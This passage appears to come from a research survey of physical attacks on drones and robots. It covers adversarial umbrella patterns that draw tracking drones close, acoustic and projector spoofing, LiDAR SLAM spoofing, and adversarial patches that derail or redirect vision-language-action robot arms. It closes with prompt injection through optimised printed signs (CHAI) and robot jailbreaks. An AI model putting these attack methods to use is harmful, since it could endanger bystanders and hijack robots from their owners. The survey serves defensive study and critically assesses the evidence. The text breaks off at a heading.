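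Trippel and colleagues proposed two changes to how accelerometers take samples. One takes pairs of samples half a vibration apart, so that the false parts cancel when the software averages them. The other randomises the timing, which prevents an attacker from producing a steady false reading. However, Jeong and colleagues found that on a drone, randomised timing spreads the false signal across frequencies, just as accidental irregularity in the timing does, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer the drone but easier to crash it.

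They instead trained a neural network to remove the resonance from the readings without using other sensors. When they played real sound to a stationary board, the network cut the typical gyroscope error from 1.47 to 0.025 radians a second. It did less well with accelerometers. On recordings from a real flight with simulated resonance added, it left errors of 2.2 to 4.1 metres per second squared, although the simulated drones crashed only when the error was 35 or more.

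## Deceiving the cameras and depth sensors of drones and mobile robots

A drone with a perfect estimate of its own position can still hit someone if its software misjudges how far away they are. Most drones that follow people estimate this distance from camera images, while many ground robots measure distances with laser scanners. Researchers have corrupted both kinds of measurement with printed patterns, sound, projectors and lasers, and in some tests a consumer drone flew within arm's reach of the person it was following.

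### How the tracking box sets the distance

A drone that follows a person keeps the tracker's box at a constant size. The height of the box in pixels, *h*, depends on the distance *d*:

*h* = *fH*/*d*

Here *H* is the person's real height and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a person who is 1.8 metres tall and 12 metres away produces a box 150 pixels high. The controller then keeps the box 150 pixels high.

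Now suppose a printed pattern makes the tracker draw a box half as tall as the person. At 12 metres the box is 75 pixels high, the normal height for a person 24 metres away, so the drone flies forward. At a distance of *d* metres the false box is 900/*d* pixels high, so it grows as the drone approaches and reaches 150 pixels at 6 metres, where the drone stops.

The same calculation works for any fraction of the person's height, so a box a quarter as tall brings the drone to a quarter of its original distance. The fraction must be of height, not area, because a box with half the area can still be 71% as tall, which would bring the drone only to 8.5 metres. Xie and colleagues, who designed the FlyTrap umbrella attack, define shrinkage by area but use length to derive the final distance. Their remark that shrinking the box to half its size halves the distance is therefore true only if "size"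 means height.

A collision requires far more shrinkage. For the drone to move from 12 metres to 0.5 metres away from the person, the tracker has to lock onto something one twenty-fourth of the person's height, or about 7.5 centimetres tall.

### An umbrella designed to shrink the box

An umbrella suits this attack because it has a large, nearly flat surface and a person can keep it folded until a drone appears. It also hides the person's upper body when opened and pointed at the drone.

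Xie and colleagues filmed people opening umbrellas in front of a drone, then used computer graphics to place candidate patterns on the umbrellas. They adjusted each pattern to make the tracker draw a small box at the umbrella's centre and give that box a high confidence score, because a drone may ignore a low-scoring box and stop following the person. They also varied the lighting, colours and viewing angle so that the pattern would work outdoors.

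A pattern computed this way for MixFormer, one of the four trackers in the study, contained a small human-like figure. A tracker that locks onto a figure of fixed size can bring the drone only part of the way to the person. If the figure is 45 centimetres tall and the person is 1.8 metres tall, the drone should stop at a quarter of its original distance.

To bring the drone closer, the team simulated views from shorter and shorter distances and required the tracker's box to be small in every one. The resulting pattern is nested, and the tracker moves to smaller and smaller parts of it as the drone approaches.

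In the white-box tests, an operator carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. The two umbrellas with nested patterns met all three distance goals, down to the 0.5-metre crash limit, from all seven starting points. The camera and tracker responded as predicted, but the tests left out wind, braking and other effects of flight.

In simulation, the attack worked about equally well when the umbrella pointed up to 10 degrees away from the drone, and it weakened badly only at around 30 degrees. Another person walking past didn't disrupt the attack in the one video the team tested, partly because the tracker searches only near the previous box.

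### Flights with commercial drones

The same team then flew three commercial drones against the umbrellas without access to their tracking software. One umbrella worked on all three, and each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
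| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

The study counts it as a crash if the drone comes within 0.5 metres, since the person can then hit it with the umbrella. In a separate demonstration, someone captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after the umbrella drew it closer.

Recordings from the Mini 4 Pro's controller support the explanation that the drone approached because the box was smaller. In one flight, the box settled on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second and descended at 2.5. Hiding the person wasn't enough, because a plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests.

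The different crash rates don't prove that the Mini 4 Pro has better software. To meet the crash limit, the two smaller drones had to close to only a quarter of their starting distance, but the Mini 4 Pro had to close to one twenty-fourth. Xie and colleagues suspect that the smaller drones also lack some of the Mini's checks on the tracker's output. They may be right, since only three of the Mini's ten flights even halved the distance. But with only ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

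### Why only one umbrella worked

The umbrella that worked on commercial drones had the human-like figure computed for MixFormer. Umbrellas with patterns computed for the other three trackers failed. The team didn't set out to test the nested patterns in these flights, so the white-box results at the crash limit and the crashes of commercial drones come from different patterns.

Tests across the four known trackers suggest why the human-like figure worked. On the single-frame measure described earlier, the patterns designed without the series of closer views scored an average of 13.1% on trackers they weren't computed for, while the nested patterns scored 4.0%. The human-like figure transferred best, at 18.2%. Any tracker that can follow people may respond to a small human shape, whereas the nested patterns seem to depend on details of one model.

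For comparison with the calculated patterns, the team digitally placed an ordinary photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. When the person and location were familiar, the photograph scored 46.3% on MixFormer, slightly better than the 42.0% for the human-like figure. When both were new, photographs scored 12.6% across all four trackers, against 34.0% for the nested patterns. But nobody flew the commercial drones against a printed photograph, so the flights don't show how much calculating the pattern contributed.

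An attacker would probably have to extract a product's tracker to make the stronger, nested pattern work against it. The team told the manufacturers about the attack before publishing, but the paper describes no fix.

### Shaking the camera until the tracker changes target

*Banshee*, the acoustic attack by Li and colleagues, moves the camera without changing the scene. Most camera drones hold the camera in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. Sound can make this gyroscope, like those used for flight, register a slow, false rotation, and the gimbal then turns the camera to compensate.

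The false rotation swings back and forth, so by itself it would only rock the camera. To keep the camera turning in one direction, the attacker watches it and shifts the sound by half a cycle whenever the camera starts to swing back. This reverses the false rotation, so the camera continues in the chosen direction.

A sudden turn of the camera can make one person appear where the tracker expects another. On the more expensive of the two drones the team measured, sound could turn the camera sideways at up to about 135 degrees a second, or 4.5 degrees between frames at 30 frames a second. Two people standing a metre apart and 13 metres from the camera are separated by about 4.4 degrees, so the second person can appear roughly where the first one was in the previous frame.

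Some trackers predict where the target will be and choose the detected person nearest that position. Others compare the target's appearance with the new image but search only near its last position. Turning the camera can mislead both kinds. The attacker runs a substitute tracker on an estimate of the drone's view to plan a new camera movement four times a second.

The attacker also has to place the second person along the direction in which the drone is vulnerable. The expensive drone's camera turned mainly sideways, while the cheaper drone's tilted mainly up and down.

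### What the sound achieved in simulation and in flight

In simulation, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials across five trackers and two gimbals. The tracker switched to the other person or vehicle in 75.0% of all trials and lost both in another 18.6%. Switching is more useful to an attacker because the drone keeps following the wrong target and its operator may not notice.

The switching rate is also better evidence of an attack's effect than the disruption rate. With no attack, the SORT tracker lost its target in 75% of simulated flights in strong, gusty wind, but it never switched targets. A high disruption rate for SORT could therefore partly reflect the tracker's fragility.

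Trackers that compare appearance were easier to redirect. DaSiamRPN, which has a feature for ignoring similar objects, switched targets in 92.6% of trials on one gimbal and 97.2% on the other, compared with 59.3% and 55.6% for SORT. After losing the correct person, DaSiamRPN was more likely to settle on another person than on the background. The attack was less effective against a camera running at 60 frames a second, because the picture moved half as far between frames.

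The most realistic test used the built-in tracker of one commercial drone hovering about 5 metres above the ground. The sound made the tracker switch targets in six of ten trials and either switch or lose its target in eight. Li and colleagues withheld the drone's model name at the manufacturer's request.

For this test, the team attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the gimbal. An attacker would need to do the same, perhaps by posing as a maintenance technician. The attacker would also need an identical gimbal to practise on, a way to track everyone's position during the attack, and control over one of the two people. Someone with that much access to a drone could sabotage it in easier ways, though a switched target might be harder to recognise as sabotage.

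The team also tested a version that required no contact, using a loudspeaker to produce the sound and a webcam to measure the gimbal's movement. The five trackers switched targets in 60 to 100% of trials, about as often as with the attached device. But the drone stood on a bench with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres below the gimbal, and the trackers ran on a separate computer. The paper's headline physical success rate of 95.5% averages eleven sets of trials, ten of which took place on the bench.

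Distance is the main obstacle to attacking a flying drone without touching it. The sound reached about 110 decibels at the gimbal. To deliver that level from 10 metres away, a loudspeaker would have to produce 130 decibels at 1 metre, according to the previous section's formula for how sound weakens with distance, and more in practice because air absorbs ultrasound. Powerful directional loudspeakers or lasers might make an attack from that distance possible, but the team didn't try them. The conference's reviewers also questioned whether other gimbals have such a clearly vulnerable direction.

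### False obstacles from two projectors

Some drones judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. The software finds matching points and calculates their depth, *z*:

*z* = *fb*/(*p*_L − *p*_R)

The distance between the lenses is *b*, and *p*_L and *p*_R are the point's horizontal positions in the left and right images. Suppose *f* is 400 pixels and the lenses are 10 centimetres apart. An object 8 metres away shifts by 5 pixels between the images. If the software wrongly matches two points that are 80 pixels apart, it calculates a depth of 0.5 metres and detects an obstacle that isn't there.

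Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, caused such mismatches with two projectors. They aimed the right-hand projector at the left lens and the left-hand one at the right lens. Each lens then recorded a different projector as the brightest object, but the software matched the two bright spots as if they were one. The false object appears where the two lines of sight cross:

false distance = *zb*/(*b* + *s*)

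Here *z* is the real distance to the projectors and *s* is the gap between them. If the projectors are 1 metre apart and 11 metres away, and the lenses are 10 centimetres apart, the false obstacle appears 1 metre from the drone.

Reflections inside the lenses can also create a mismatch. A strong light produces a faint green spot on the opposite side of the image, and the software can match the spots from the two lenses. Attacks using these reflections usually failed on the drone during the day, probably because its cameras reduced their exposure in response to the bright light.

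The attack also worked against neural networks that estimate depth. The team fed three of them photographs from real attacks on a separate stereo camera. Both the bright beams and the reflections deceived two of the networks. The third, AANet, produced a false obstacle from the beams but not from the reflections, which it may have smoothed away.

In tests on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, the team counted the attack as successful if the drone detected a false obstacle closer than 6 metres, the distance at which its avoidance system reacts. By this measure, the attack worked from up to 13 metres at night and 7 metres by day. The paper's abstract gives 15 and 8 metres, the greatest distances at which any false depth appeared. In flight, the light could make the drone stop suddenly or drift away. Obstacle avoidance takes priority over the pilot's controls, so pushing the stick forward would not override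 it.

The Phantom is an old model, so these ranges may not apply to current drones with different cameras and software. FlyTrap could in principle bring a drone close enough for the projectors to work, which is why its tests included a 6-metre goal. Xie and colleagues measured only whether drones came that close and didn't combine the two attacks.

### False points in a robot's laser scan

Many ground robots use LiDAR, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance to a surface is half the speed of light multiplied by the travel time, so a 20-nanosecond delay makes the surface appear 3 metres farther away. An attacker can create false reflections by firing laser pulses at the sensor, and the timing of these pulses determines where the false points appear.

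A robot can use these points to find its position through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). It compares each scan with earlier ones, works out how far it must have moved for the walls and other surfaces to line up, and adds the new scan to its map. If enough false points move together, the software may attribute their movement to the robot.

A simplified SLAM program might find the best fit by averaging the apparent movement of every point. If the robot is standing still but 20% of the points are false and shift by 10 centimetres in each scan, the average shift is 2 centimetres. At ten scans a second, the estimated position drifts by 20 centimetres a second. Real SLAM software gives less weight to points that fit badly, so the attacker has to create a false pattern that fits well.

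*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false depth-sensor points to attack localisation systems for self-driving vehicles. In real-world experiments, the false points caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical traffic lane, in three popular SLAM algorithms.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extended the attack to a sensor rig resembling a small mobile robot. A camera located the rig's LiDAR, and a motorised turntable kept the attacking laser aimed at it as the rig moved. The attack succeeded nearly every time against three algorithms. At least one of these, FAST-LIO2, combines LiDAR with motion readings from an IMU, but these readings didn't prevent the error.

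These results are strong evidence that false points can corrupt a position estimate, but the rig wasn't steering itself. The researchers recorded its sensor data and compared the estimated paths with and without the attack. A robot that acted on the false position would move, changing both its next scan and the attacker's aim. It might hit something, or a bumper or another sensor might stop it first. The experiment also used only one LiDAR model.

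### Hiding vehicles from detectors overhead

Drones that survey traffic or search an area use object detectors, which look for every vehicle in an image without a user selecting one first. An adversarial patch on or near a vehicle can lower the detector's confidence enough that it no longer reports the vehicle. Fooling a detector is harder in aerial images than in street-level ones because the patch occupies so few pixels.

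In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed their decals around this limit. In their simulated images, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal 2 metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. Detail finer than a pixel would blur together before it reached the model. They also printed and scanned 216 colours to see which their printer could reproduce.

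The study compared each decal with a control of the same size. This control is needed because covering part of a roof can confuse a detector whatever the pattern. Most of the decals' apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The patterns themselves added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate on any of the four detectors. Some models that label every pixel in an image were more vulnerable.

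The team photographed printed decals and found no sign that the attack worked outside the simulation. But the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the attack.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared two placements for patches computed with full knowledge of YOLOv3, an older detector. In digital images, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5%, while a patch on the roof lowered it by 72.6%.

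In the printed-patch results that Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and co-workers, patches on a car's roof reduced the detector's confidence more than strips around the car did. On a side street photographed from about 40 metres up, roof patches left the detector with 20 to 34% of its normal confidence, while strips left it with 43 to 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint disrupt the strips, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Roof patches were still unreliable, and in a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, one left the detector with 75% of its normal confidence.

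In their digital tests, the detector scored 56.2% on a standard measure of accuracy without patches, 20.0% with a random roof patch and 6.0% with an optimised one. Most of the drop therefore didn't require an adversarial pattern, which shows why a control is necessary. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee found that adding simulated weather while computing a patch made it less effective at lowering the detector's confidence, and they concluded that this step was unnecessary. Yet in ordinary test images, patches computed with weather reduced detection accuracy more than those computed without it in all three arrangements tested.

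Earlier physical tests also disagree. Shrestha and colleagues cite the Du study as evidence that these patches can work outdoors. They also cite a study by Hartnett and co-workers that found the attack much harder from overhead and suggested that earlier work had overstated the threat. A plain tarpaulin might hide a car from a drone just as well, but none of these studies used one as a control.

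## Visual attacks on robots whose movements come from a neural network

A robot arm that runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model uses one network to produce its movements directly, whereas a drone's tracker only draws a box around its target and ordinary software then decides how fast to fly. A printed pattern that changes the output of the arm's network therefore changes what the arm does. In simulation, such patterns have made arms fail every task without altering the instruction or planting a backdoor in the model during training. Tests on real arms are fewer and have weaker controls.

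### From a picture to a movement

OpenVLA, the model that most of these studies attack, outputs seven numbers at a time. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last opens or closes the gripper. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

OpenVLA contains a language model, which chooses from a fixed list of words. OpenVLA's designers divided the range of each position and rotation number into 256 steps so that the model can choose movements in the same way. Neighbouring steps differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the choice by one step barely changes the movement, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*.

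Other models, such as π0 and RDT, start with random values and refine them in several passes into a smooth series of movements, rather than choosing movements from a list.

### When a small error grows

Suppose a patch shifts every movement 2 millimetres to the left. The shortest tasks in LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tests that most of these studies use, allow 220 steps. If nothing corrected the error, the hand would be 44 centimetres off by the last step.

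Normally each new picture shows the drift, and the model steers back. If it removes a tenth of the sideways gap at every step, the gap after each step is

0.9 × gap + 2 mm

The error settles at 20 millimetres. That could make the gripper miss a thin handle, but it wouldn't matter much when the robot is dropping something into a basket.

The model corrects errors less well when the arm carries out several movements from one picture. With 32 movements per picture, the error would reach 6.4 centimetres before the model could respond. The patch may also interfere with correction, since it appears in the pictures the model uses to detect the error. If the patch made the model remove only a hundredth of the error at each step, the error would settle at 20 centimetres. If it made a cup appear to be somewhere else, the model would guide the hand to the wrong place and keep it there.

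Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team with similar surnames, simulated attacks on a robot arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. One older attack caused brief deviations from which the arm usually recovered, while their own caused repeated overshoots and detours. Their attack was less effective on short, tightly constrained movements, where they think the arm could correct small errors before the task ended.

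### Pushing the movement away from the correct one

The 2024 study was the first systematic test of patches against VLA models. Its strongest attack takes each number the model should output and finds the end of the range farthest from it. It then adjusts the patch to bring the prediction towards that end:

minimise (predicted value − farthest value)²

If the correct movement is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the patch pulls the prediction towards −1. The attacker calculates this prediction as an average of all 256 steps, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This average changes smoothly as the patch changes, unlike the choice of a single step, so the attacker can compute a gradient. This requires access to the internals of the whole model.

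In LIBERO, the patch covered about 5% of the picture and hid neither the arm nor any object. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and 100% with the strongest patch. The attacker computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained for long tasks, and the patch also worked on three versions trained for other tasks.

However, an ordinary attack borrowed from image classification, which only makes the correct step less likely, already caused 99.5% of tasks to fail. The new attack caused larger errors, moving the first position number by 21.0% of the greatest possible deviation, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary attack. The failure rate alone understates the difference between the attacks, because a robot is more likely to hit something when its unexpected movements are larger.

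Some errors did less harm than others. In one set of tasks, forcing any of the three position numbers to zero made at least 97% of attempts fail, while zeroing one of the rotation numbers made 37.4% fail. Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that the arm can pick up many objects without that rotation.

### Disturbing the image encoder

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) works at an earlier stage. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compute a patch that changes the lists of numbers the visual encoder passes to the language model. The patch also disrupts the match between those numbers and the words of the task:

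maximise *a* × (change in the image's numbers) + (1 − *a*) × (change in their match with the words)

The constant *a* sets the balance between the two aims. The attacker needs the encoders, but not the rest of the model or any knowledge of how the robot moves. This helps the attacker when a manufacturer builds a private robot model around a public encoder.

The method applies to different models because they all have a visual encoder, but that doesn't mean one patch works on all of them. Xu and colleagues computed new patches for each of the three models they tested. Averaged over the four LIBERO sets, the arms failed this often:

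| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| OpenVLA with a hardened encoder | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |

The random patch did far more damage to OpenVLA here than in the 2024 study, probably because of its position. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover an important object. The fairest way to measure the calculated pattern's effect is therefore to subtract the random patch's effect, which leaves 53 percentage points for OpenVLA and 27 for π0.

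OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the arm's wrist, and this second view may help them resist the attack. But the attack pasted a separate patch into each camera's picture. In a real workspace, a printed patch would shift around in the wrist camera's view and often leave it, so these results don't show how well a single printed patch would work.

### Why the patches look like robot arms

Both teams noticed that many of their patches resembled parts of a robot arm, although the calculations did not include this as a goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm fills much of almost every training picture. Patches for π0, which was trained on wrist-camera pictures from the start, looked less like arms.

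*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* supports this explanation. It compared the encoder's output with and without a patch from the 2024 attack and found strong robot-like features where the patch was, which it calls a "phantom robot". A model that mistakes the patch for the robot's arm would misjudge where the hand is, so even a sensible correction would move the real hand the wrong way.

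### Hardening the encoder

Xu and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA's encoder to ignore patches. They kept computing new patches during training and adjusted the encoder so that its output for a patched picture was nearly the same as for the original. A second term in the training loss kept the encoder's output for ordinary pictures close to that of the old encoder, so the rest of the model needed no retraining.

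The hardened encoder almost eliminated the effect of random patches but lowered ordinary performance by about 1.5 percentage points. Calculated patches still caused the arm to fail often, in 65.8% of tasks with EDPA patches and 78.3% with the strongest patches from the 2024 study. On long tasks, EDPA patches caused failure 91.2% of the time.

It is unclear from the main results whether the attacker recomputed the patches against the hardened encoder. If not, an adaptive attack might work better, so 65.8% may be too optimistic.

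### Using one patch on several models

Patches from the 2024 study transferred poorly to LLaRA, a robot model with a different design. According to the paper's supplement, the failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3% on the easiest tasks, and by no more than about 15 percentage points on any set of tasks. The test had no random patch for comparison, so some of the rise may come from the patch covering a corner of the picture.

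In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues designed a single patch to work on unknown models by computing it in a feature space that different models share. In later comparisons, other teams found limited transfer. On π0-FAST, a version of π0, the patch caused 26.0% of tasks to fail, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary picture of the same size.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had more success in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They computed a patch on FastWAM, a model that predicts both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. They targeted the model's internal values just before it turns them into movements. In simulation, the better of their two patches made LaWAM, a model they hadn't used in the calculation, fail 63% of tasks. LaWAM failed 1% with no patch, 8% with a random one and 19% with the patch from Lu and colleagues.

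An attack can therefore transfer between robot models, but this depends heavily on how the attacker computes the patch. The patch was also conspicuous, at 25 centimetres square, and lay directly under an object the robot had to handle.

### Attacks with less information

An attacker may see only the start of a task. Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch from the first 30 pictures of an attempt and left it unchanged for the rest. They placed it where the model's attention was strongest and computed a pattern that drew attention away from the objects named in the task. The pattern also pushed the robot's hand towards sharp turns. Averaged over the LIBERO sets, the patch made 81% of OpenVLA's attempts fail, compared with 55 to 59% for the 2024 attacks under the same limit. A patch designed from only ten pictures made 59% fail.

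These figures probably leave out tasks that the robot couldn't do anyway, because one older attack scored 12% on long tasks that OpenVLA fails almost half the time without a patch.

The attacker still needs time and information from inside the model. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful processor. At ten movements a second, the longest LIBERO tasks would end after 52 seconds, so the method would work better against a robot that repeats the same job than against one that does a job once.

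*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack whose black-box form needs no information about the network's internals. DURA partly covers an ordinary picture with noise, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. After each step, the attacker adjusts the picture to bring the robot's output closer to a chosen movement. The generator keeps the result looking like a normal picture instead of a patch of noise.

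DURA's black-box version submits many variations of a picture and observes the robot's predicted movements. In LIBERO, it made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of tasks and π0-FAST fail 100%. The unadjusted pictures caused failure rates of 39.5% and 20.8%, respectively. With access to the model's internals, DURA made both models fail 100% of tasks.

Each black-box patch took about 200,000 queries. With only 12,800 queries, the failure rate in one test was 49%. A manufacturer could limit queries to a model on its servers, but not to one inside a robot that the attacker has bought. The evidence that DURA patches look natural comes from six computed measures, not from people who worked near one.

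Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, printed an attack pattern on a ball 6 centimetres across rather than on a flat patch, and calculated the pattern using only the models' outputs. In simulated tasks on a clear table, the ball cut RDT's average success from about 60% to 27% and π0's from 77% to 37%. (The paper's own averages are slightly lower than its 13 task results imply.) With clutter and changing light, success fell from about a third to 2% for both models.

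They didn't test a plain ball, so it isn't clear how much the pattern contributed. When only one camera could see the ball, the success rate fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, about half as much as when all three could. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts adversarial textures on the objects the robot handles.

### Tests on real arms

Some papers label results "physical" when they mean that the attacker computed the patch on a model trained with real-world pictures and then tested it in simulation. The 100% failure rate under that heading in the 2024 study and the 79.3% for black-box DURA are both simulation results. Actual trials with printed patterns gave these failure rates:

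| Study | Model and task | Without the pattern | With the pattern | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | OpenVLA, several tasks | Failures excluded | 43% | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | OpenVLA, bottle into pot | 28% | 88% | 50 per condition |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | OpenVLA, toy from bowl to bowl | 42% | 92% | 50 per condition |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT, five tasks | 57% | 82% | Not given |
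| Yang and colleagues | π0, five tasks | 40% | 72% | Not given |

The 43% covers only tasks that the robot completed without the patch. A robot that isn't fully reliable would fail some of these on a second attempt anyway, so the patch probably didn't cause all of the failures.

The 2026 patch trials are the strongest evidence, because the drop in success is much too large to be chance. They used an 18-centimetre square on a rigid stand, facing the overhead camera. A plain square in the same place might also have caused some failures, but nobody tested one. In simulation, random patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate to 47% at most, so a plain square is unlikely to explain failure rates of about 90%.

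On the real robot, the success rate fell by 26 percentage points for RDT and 32 for π0. Yang and colleagues write that it dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that remained in the real trials.

### Making a robot fail and making it obey

A robot that fails isn't necessarily doing what the attacker wants. It may drop an object, run out of time or swing its arm unpredictably. A swinging arm can be dangerous even if nobody chose its direction. In real-world trials, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw erratic movements that they considered a risk to people nearby.

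Han and colleagues measured control separately, as the share of steps in which the robot made the movement the attacker chose, such as staying still. White-box DURA caused every task to fail but produced the chosen movement in 82.0% of steps. The black-box version did so in 67.3%. Without a patch, the robot already made that movement in 25.0% of steps.

In a demonstration, a real Franka arm stopped when a printed DURA patch came into view, resumed its task when someone removed the patch, and stopped again when the patch reappeared. The paper gives no number of trials and reports no test with a plain picture, so the demonstration doesn't establish how reliable the attack is.

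In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker could move the same patch under another object to choose which object the robot would fail to handle, but had no control over what the robot did instead.

Making the robot complete a different task is harder, because it requires a long series of correct movements. Earlier attacks matched a recording of the chosen task, but Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* that small deviations soon took the arm to positions that weren't in the recording. They instead ran the robot with the patch, recorded where it went, and used the same model to generate the actions it would take there if given the attacker's task. They then recomputed the patch and repeated the process, concentrating on the point where progress stopped.

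Across five models in LIBERO, these patches made the robot complete the attacker's task in 50.6% of attempts with new arrangements of objects, compared with 46.2% for the earlier method. Success rates ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the model. Random noise never succeeded. Counting only attempts that complete the attacker's task shows the pattern's effect more clearly than counting any failure, as some studies do, because blocking part of a picture is very unlikely to make a robot carry out one particular task.

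In a test on a real SO-101 robot arm, the user asked the arm to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. With the earlier method, it did so in 4 of 15, and the difference could be due to chance.

The attacker needed access to the model's internals, a separate patch for each pair of tasks, and a robot that could already do the second task. In simulation, rewording the user's instruction cut the patches' success rate on one model, InstructVLA, from 72.8% to 19.6%. The patches succeeded at most 12% of the time on another version of that model. The chosen tasks were harmless, so the experiments don't show that a patch could direct an arm to strike someone.

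### Learned grasping and walking

Some robots use a smaller network only to decide where to grip an object. Wang and colleagues (2026) cite three studies, published between 2019 and 2025, in which subtle changes to pixels or to an object's shape made grasps worse or less stable. Unlike a patch, a change in shape can affect the grip itself as well as the network's choice of where to grip. To separate the two effects, a test would need to compare the network with a good conventional grasp planner on the same object. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2022 physical attack on an arm that had learned its movements by imitation, so the weakness is older than VLA models.

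Many walking controllers rely on joint sensors and an IMU instead of a camera, so a printed patch wouldn't affect them. False gyroscope readings could in principle unbalance a walking robot, but the drone experiments don't show how one would react, and none of the patch studies above tested walking robots.

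## Instructions planted where a robot can see or hear them

If a robot plans with a language model, an attacker can use plain words printed on a sign or spoken near the microphone, rather than the patches in the previous section, whose patterns carry no message. This is prompt injection, like the calendar attacks on Gemini, but the attacker only needs a place where the robot will look or listen, not the victim's email address.

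### Why a robot may obey a sign

A robot of this kind sends a camera image and a written task to a vision-language model. The model answers in text, for example by naming a rooftop to land on or an action such as "stop", and conventional software carries out the answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, whose title is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", describe the model roughly like this:

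*y* = *f*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*))

Here *V* turns the image *I* into lists of numbers, *T* does the same for the written task *p*, and the language model *f* combines them to produce the answer *y*. Both sets of numbers are in the same space so that the model can connect the word "roof" with a picture of one. Words in the picture can therefore affect the answer much as words in the task do. The formula has no term for the owner's authority. Training may teach the model to give the task more weight than a sign, but a well-chosen sign can overcome that tendency.

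Spoken instructions lose even more information about their source, because many robots convert speech to text before the language model receives it. The same words produce the same transcript whether the owner or a stranger says them.

Since 2024, researchers have also jailbroken robots controlled by language models, meaning they got the robots to abandon their own safety rules. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit* reports a case on a commercial humanoid made by Unitree.

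### Why simple signs often failed

Showing a robot a sign with an order on it often doesn't work. Burbano and colleagues tried this on DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the road. With pedestrians on a crossing, the system chose to stop despite two differently worded signs telling the car to go ahead. When the team changed only the colours of the second sign, the system chose to drive on.

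The team therefore searched for wording and colours together. Their attacker knows the robot's task and its standing instructions, and can send test images to the same model, but can't see inside it. First, a separate language model suggests short phrases, learns which ones worked on a set of test images, and suggests more. A second search then combines these phrases with different colours for the letters and background:

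maximise the number of images *i* for which *f*(*p*, *I*_*i* with sign *s*) = *t*

The sign *s* is one combination of phrase and colours, and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker has no gradient to follow, so they try random combinations, keep the ones that work on the most images, and then try similar ones.

Counting successes over many images matters because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. In the landing task, signs designed for a single image worked 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many images worked 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones.

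To find out how much the wording and colours each contributed, the team optimised them separately:

| Task and model | Poor wording, optimised colours | Good wording, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Aerial tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Aerial tracking, InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |

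Wording mattered more than colour in all four cases. But for landing with GPT-4o, good wording in plain colours still failed about three quarters of the time.

### What the optimised signs achieved

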